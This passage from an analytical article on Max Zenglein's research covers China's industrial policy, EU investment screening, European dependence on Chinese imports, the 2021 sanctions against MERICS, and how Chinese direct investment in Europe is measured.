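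They found that the government sorts industries into three types. "Future industries", such as quantum computing and humanoid robots, still need scientific breakthroughs before companies can sell products widely. "Emerging industries", such as electric vehicles and new materials, have products but are still growing and changing. "Traditional industries", such as textiles, are already established.

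Officials want traditional, emerging and future industries to help one another. Research turns a future industry into an emerging one, and traditional industries then buy the new technology and become more productive. Their orders help young suppliers grow. Experience in emerging industries guides the next round of research, as when makers of humanoid robots build on what companies have learned from industrial robots. To speed this up, the government certifies promising firms, gives them better access to loans, land and laboratories, and introduces suppliers to buyers.

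Textiles show how this is supposed to work in an old industry. By the mid-2000s, rising wages and land prices were making clothing production on the coast less competitive. Local governments often told firms with outdated equipment to move inland or abroad, or face closure. Made in China 2025 also gave them the option to stay and modernise. The plan's guidelines for the industry recommend new fibres for aircraft and medicine, equipment that saves water in dyeing, and automatic weaving and sewing. Software can predict when a machine will break down, and AI can help a factory make customised clothes in large numbers. In a 2017 survey of light manufacturers, about 73 per cent said they were upgrading their technology to cope with higher costs, and only about 10 per cent said they were relocating.

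The results were uneven. By 2020 almost all large textile and clothing firms had a government certificate for green production, but only a handful had qualified for the automated and digital factory scheme. The industry has been slow to adopt robots. China's share of world textile and clothing exports has also fallen since 2014, although the country remains a very strong exporter.

Chips are a different problem because another country can stop China from buying what it needs. In its first five years, the chip fund described in the 2016 report focused mainly on expanding production. The equipment makers AMEC and Naura together received only about 2 per cent of its money. The fund's management then faced corruption cases, and Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-owned company that had coordinated much of the effort, entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2021. The United States tightened its export controls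 the next year.

According to Schindowski and colleagues, the government has since relied on a smaller group of companies led by Huawei. Planners identify the missing technologies, and Huawei brings together manufacturers and research institutes to develop them. The group's most important project is a Chinese machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography. The authors acknowledge that they can confirm little of this, since the government now publishes less about chips, and that part of their list of participants rests on another analyst's educated guess. They add that the chipmaker SMIC has to reserve some of its capacity for Huawei's phone chips and is reportedly uneasy about Huawei's growing power.

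## Europe's economic ties with China and his part in the debate

Chinese direct investment in Europe peaked in 2016, the year Wübbeke and colleagues published their report on Made in China 2025. Foreign direct investment (FDI) gives a foreign owner a lasting stake in a business, through a takeover or new facilities. Most of the Chinese investment in 2016 went into takeovers, and the report's advice to European governments dealt mainly with those.

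### The advice of 2016

Zenglein and his four co-authors thought most Chinese investment benefited the companies concerned, and wanted Europe to keep welcoming it. But they worried that a buyer backed by state money could take over a technology leader and move the technology to China, while European investors had no comparable access to Chinese companies. They suggested several new powers, which would all apply equally to state-led investors from any country.

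State-backed buyers would have to disclose who owned and financed them. Governments would review more takeovers for national security, as the United States does, and would look beyond arms makers to suppliers of machinery and business software. Competition authorities could treat all state-owned companies from one country as a single firm, so several small purchases would count as purchases by one large buyer.

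The authors had doubts about their two boldest ideas. The first, "reciprocity", would have let a foreign investor enter a European industry only if its home country was similarly open in that industry. This would have breached EU law and required a treaty change. The second was to review state-led takeovers for signs of a systematic effort to acquire core technology, with power to attach conditions to a deal or block it. The authors called such a reform "currently politically highly unlikely".

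They also wanted public investment and government orders for European cyber defence companies, partly so that these firms would have less reason to accept foreign takeover offers. They wanted governments to ask China for an official explanation of its market-share targets, and to consider a case at the World Trade Organization if talks failed. The two proposals were in some tension, since European governments would have been favouring their own suppliers while challenging China for doing the same. The authors answered that the European programme would be small and would serve security.

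### What became EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2019/452* set up the European Union's first common framework for investment screening, in which governments review foreign investments and can refuse them or attach conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* replaces it and will apply from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

| Proposal of 2016 | 2019 law | 2026 law |
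|---|---|---|
| Wider security screening | Each country decides whether to screen | Every country must screen investments in a minimum list of sensitive fields |
| Disclosure by state-backed buyers | Governments share details of ownership and funding | Countries must also alert each other to state-controlled buyers in the listed fields |
| Reciprocity | Left to other trade and investment policies | Grounds for refusal remain security and public order |
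| Screening for systematic technology purchases | Critical technologies and state control count as security factors | The Commission can also assess several investments together |

The report was too gloomy about technology screening. Little more than two years later, EU law expressly allowed governments to consider a takeover's effect on artificial intelligence, robotics and semiconductors. But the test was whether the deal threatened security or public order, so a government could not use the law to stop a sale merely because a valuable industry might move abroad.

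The report came out nine months before the European Commission proposed the 2019 law, but this timing does not show that the report influenced it. Wübbeke and colleagues described arguments over recent takeovers that were already fierce, and in February 2017 the German, French and Italian governments asked the Commission to act. According to the preamble to the 2019 law, the EU's main trading partners already had screening systems. The report had recommended the American system as an example, so the report and the law may have drawn on the same model. Better evidence of influence would be an official who cited the report, or a provision of the law that first appeared in the report.

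The 2026 law makes investment screening mandatory, but it may change less than that implies. *Chinese Investment Rebounds Despite Growing Frictions* (2025), by Kratz, Zenglein and colleagues, reported that 24 of the 27 member states already had a screening system by February 2025. The next edition of this regular study of Chinese FDI, *Chinese Investment Rises to 7-Year High* (2026), by Kratz, Mischer and colleagues, reported that the European Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to overrule national decisions, but the proposal failed because the Council, which represents the member states, opposed it. A government that disagrees with the Commission will have to explain its decision, but it can still approve the investment.

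### Which imports are dangerous to lose

Investment screening does not cover goods that Europe buys from China. In spring 2020, Europe ran short of protective masks, and many politicians concluded that it depended too much on Chinese factories. Zenglein (2020), in *Mapping and Recalibrating Europe's Economic Interdependence with China*, tried to work out where this was true.

He began with a test that anyone can apply to trade statistics. The EU is "strategically dependent" on China for a product if it meets three conditions:

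- the EU imports more of the product than it exports;
- more than half of those imports come from China;
- China has more than 30 per cent of the world market.

The third condition matters because a buyer with one main supplier can switch if there are plenty of others. Zenglein adapted the method from the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank. In 2019, 659 of more than 5,600 product categories met the test, and they made up 43 per cent of the value of EU imports from China.

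Many of these were phones, toys, furniture and other consumer goods that an economy can do without. He therefore added a second step, which counted a dependence as "critical" if losing the product could disrupt the economy or leave it vulnerable, given the know-how, money and time needed to replace it. That left 103 categories in electronics, chemicals, metals and minerals, and medical products. China supplied about 97 per cent of the EU's imports of the antibiotic chloramphenicol, 95 per cent of one kind of magnesium and 63 per cent of printed circuit boards. The boards are much simpler than advanced chips, but the chips can't be used without them.

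Masks were only briefly in this group, because Europe had the machines and materials to make its own. Most of the critical products were also fairly simple, and European companies had moved their production to China to save money. Replacing the Chinese supply would be slow and expensive, but it would not require new inventions.

The first step depends on thresholds, so a product with a 49 per cent Chinese share drops out while one with 51 per cent stays in, but another researcher can repeat it. The second step is less reliable because it depends on judgement about what an economy can do without. Trade statistics also miss Chinese parts inside goods that Europe buys from other countries, so the count of 103 may be too low.

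Zenglein thought that Europeans overestimated their dependence on China as a market. On average, China took 2.4 per cent of EU member states' exports in 2019, against 5.7 per cent for the United States. In a sample of 25 large listed companies, the average share of revenue from China was 11.2 per cent, almost the same as in 2016. Ten of the 25 figures were estimates, because the companies did not publish their Chinese revenue. Volkswagen sold nearly 40 per cent of its vehicles in China, but it owned only part of the joint ventures that made most of them, and he estimated China's share of its revenue at 21 per cent.

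China also needed Europe, because the EU bought almost 20 per cent of its exports and Chinese factories relied on European machinery that was harder to replace than masks or toys. Zenglein therefore expected Beijing to avoid punishing companies whose technology it needed and to target "scapegoats" it could do without. He noted that China had seldom acted on its threats against Europe, and he worried more about governments and companies that kept quiet before anyone threatened them. He advised Europe to keep trading with China, act together and build common defences against economic pressure.

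Zenglein's argument that mutual dependence would restrain Beijing has held up less well than the product test. In late 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some European car suppliers had to stop production lines. China also now depends less on Europe. MERICS's *Growing asymmetry*, which introduces a later database of trade dependence, describes a shift from rough balance to a "huge imbalance" as China developed its own versions of goods it used to import.

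Other researchers reached similar findings but drew different lessons. *The EU's ability to manage critical dependences while engaging with the world*, from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, also found low dependence overall and serious exposure in some groups of products. The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2022), part of a German investment company, used Zenglein's definition and called for a broader range of suppliers, even if this meant lower profits at first. DGAP (2022), a German foreign-policy institute, also wanted less reliance on single sources for specific goods, and clear government messages that would push companies to manage their own risks. *Should the EU Pursue a Strategic Ginseng Policy?*, from the Brussels trade-policy institute ECIPE, questioned whether there was any general case for alarm beyond oil and gas.

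### The press and the sanctions of 2021

In November 2020, Reuters quoted Zenglein on his finding about Europe's critical dependence on China, in a story about German companies expanding there. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reprinted the story as *'Better off thanks to China'* (2020), bringing MERICS's work to its own readers.

Four months later, on 22 March 2021, the EU sanctioned Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China responded the same day by sanctioning ten people and four organisations, including MERICS, the only research institute among them. Zenglein was not one of the ten people. The Chinese foreign ministry accused those it sanctioned of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of maliciously spreading lies and disinformation.

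MERICS said it regretted the decision and rejected the accusations. The ministry had not named a publication or an error, so outsiders could not check the accusations. In his most recent study, Zenglein had warned Europeans not to exaggerate the danger from China.

The sanctions also hurt China's commercial interests. In December 2020 the EU and China had agreed in principle on an investment treaty that would have opened some Chinese industries to European companies. Such access was part of the aim of the reciprocity proposed in the 2016 report. In May 2021 the European Parliament refused to consider the treaty while its members were under sanctions.

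### Counting Chinese investment

Zenglein became an author of the yearly study of Chinese FDI that MERICS and Rhodium Group were already publishing. He was not an author of the 2020 edition, but he was the second of five authors on the May 2025 edition, which came out shortly before he left for Singapore.

The study exists because official statistics do not reliably show where Chinese money goes. China's own figures assign about two thirds of its foreign investment to Hong Kong and other offshore centres, though the money often only passes through them. Rhodium Group's *China Comprehensive Direct Investment Tracking (CDIT) Methodology* (2024) describes how analysts instead collect individual deals from company announcements, regulators and other public sources, then trace each one to its Chinese owner and the country where the business operates. They count new plants, expansions and purchases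 of at least 10 per cent of a company's voting shares. The European study uses only deals worth more than five million dollars.

The study adds investment in a large plant to its totals as construction proceeds, so it excludes projects that have not started building from completed investment. The battery maker CATL announced a factory in Hungary worth more than seven billion euros, but the study recorded only 1.6 billion of that for 2024.

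By this method, Chinese companies invested 10 billion euros in the EU and the United Kingdom in 2024. Investment was 47 per cent higher than in 2023, the first significant rise since 2016, but still only about a fifth of the 2016 total, which BOFIT (2025) put at more than 50 billion euros. The form of investment had also changed, with new plants and other greenfield projects making up 59 per cent of the total. Most of these projects produced electric cars or their batteries. Hungary received 31 per cent of the investment. Germany, France and the United Kingdom together received 20 per cent, down from an average of 52 per cent in the previous five years.

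Kratz and colleagues found mixed evidence that Beijing was rewarding its friends with investment, as some Europeans suspected because Hungary had opposed EU duties on Chinese electric cars. Hungary offered low costs, an established car industry and generous subsidies, and South Korean companies had invested heavily there too. Poland had similar advantages but voted for the duties, and it attracted little Chinese investment in electric cars, which suggests a political motive. But Germany voted against the duties, and in 2024 it received its smallest amount of Chinese FDI in 15 years.

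They also examined what the host countries gained. When CATL started production in the German state of Thuringia, nearly half of its workers there came from China, but by late 2024 the share had fallen to 23 per cent. At BYD's Hungarian bus plant, the share of European components rose from about 20 per cent to between 30 and 50 per cent in two years. They did not claim that every plant would follow the same course.

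The method has gaps. About 40 per cent of the larger deals in Rhodium's worldwide data have no published value, so analysts estimate it, and the estimates can change a lot. The 2025 edition valued BYD's car plant in Hungary at about 1.4 billion euros, and the 2026 edition at 4.2 billion. The data also leave out profits that a subsidiary reinvests and loans from its parent company. This may matter more as Chinese factories in Europe become profitable. Volkswagen, for example, reinvested 90 per cent of its 2019 profits from China in the country. The data also exclude licensing deals and partnerships, which give Chinese companies a role in Europe without a large investment.

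Zenglein and his co-authors expected Chinese takeovers in Europe to stay level or rise modestly in 2025. Takeovers rose by 89 per cent, and total investment reached 16.8 billion euros, according to the 2026 edition by Kratz and colleagues, which Zenglein did not co-write. Three deals accounted for 44 per cent of the value of takeovers, and Zenglein and his co-authors had warned that a few large purchases could cause a jump. Their longer-term doubts look sounder, since Chinese companies announced only 5.2 billion euros of new greenfield projects in 2025, down from 16.9 billion in 2023.

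The new screening law also has a gap for greenfield projects. They made up 53 per cent of Chinese investment in 2025, but the European Union lets each country decide whether new plants need advance approval. The law is best suited to takeovers, the kind of investment that worried Zenglein and his colleagues in 2016.

### Overcapacity and the choice between exports and factories

China has overcapacity in several industries, meaning its factories can produce more than they can sell at prices that cover costs. Its households spend too little to absorb the surplus. In the 2025 study, Zenglein and his co-authors argued that weak growth, rising overcapacity and fierce competition at home were pushing Chinese companies abroad, and that higher profit margins made Europe attractive. Zenglein also told the press when discussing the study that the EU remained attractive for Chinese investment.

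A Chinese carmaker can reach European customers by exporting or by building a factory in Europe. If trade barriers are low, it will usually export, because it already has spare capacity at home. Higher tariffs can make a European factory worthwhile. But if the EU also requires many local parts, the factory may cost too much, and the company may build in Turkey or Morocco instead, or license its technology to a European partner. Kratz and colleagues therefore wanted any conditions on investors to be well targeted, so that they could bring more of the valuable work to Europe without driving the investment away.

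So far, exporting to Europe has been easier than producing there. China sent 922,000 vehicles to Europe in 2025, while the three Chinese car plants planned there were expected to make about 215,000 a year at first. The value of Chinese car exports to Europe rose by 15 per cent and their number by 29 per cent, so the average value per car fell by about 11 per cent. The yuan's 8.4 per cent fall against the euro during the year could explain much of that. EU duties against dumping and subsidies covered only about 9 per cent of Chinese exports to Europe.

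Economists who favour open trade say Europeans benefit from these low prices. If the Chinese state subsidises a battery or a solar panel, the European buyer receives part of the subsidy. Zenglein himself noted in 2020 that cheap Chinese goods left Europeans with more money to spend on other things. Duties reduce that gain, raise costs for manufacturers that use Chinese parts, and may provoke retaliation.

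Supporters of stronger defences reply that Europe should consider more than today's prices. When a factory closes, its suppliers and skilled workers may disperse, and Europe may be unable to rebuild the industry if China later raises prices or cuts off supplies. The strength of this argument depends on the product. Zenglein's 2020 test gives little reason to protect toy makers but more reason to keep some production of magnets or circuit boards. Cars are harder to classify. Europe has many other suppliers, so the case for protecting its carmakers rests more on jobs and technology than on the risk of shortages.

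In early 2026 the Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act, which would put conditions on investors in key industries if their home country has more than 40 per cent of world production. In practice this would mostly affect Chinese clean-technology companies. The act would also favour goods "made in Europe" in public purchasing. Kratz and colleagues warned in 2026 that the rules could lead some Chinese companies to build in Europe and others to give up on parts of the market. In 2016 Zenglein and his co-authors wanted governments to examine whether China's preference for local products broke world trade rules. The proposal complicates that legal argument, because China could now raise the same question about Europe's preference for its own products.
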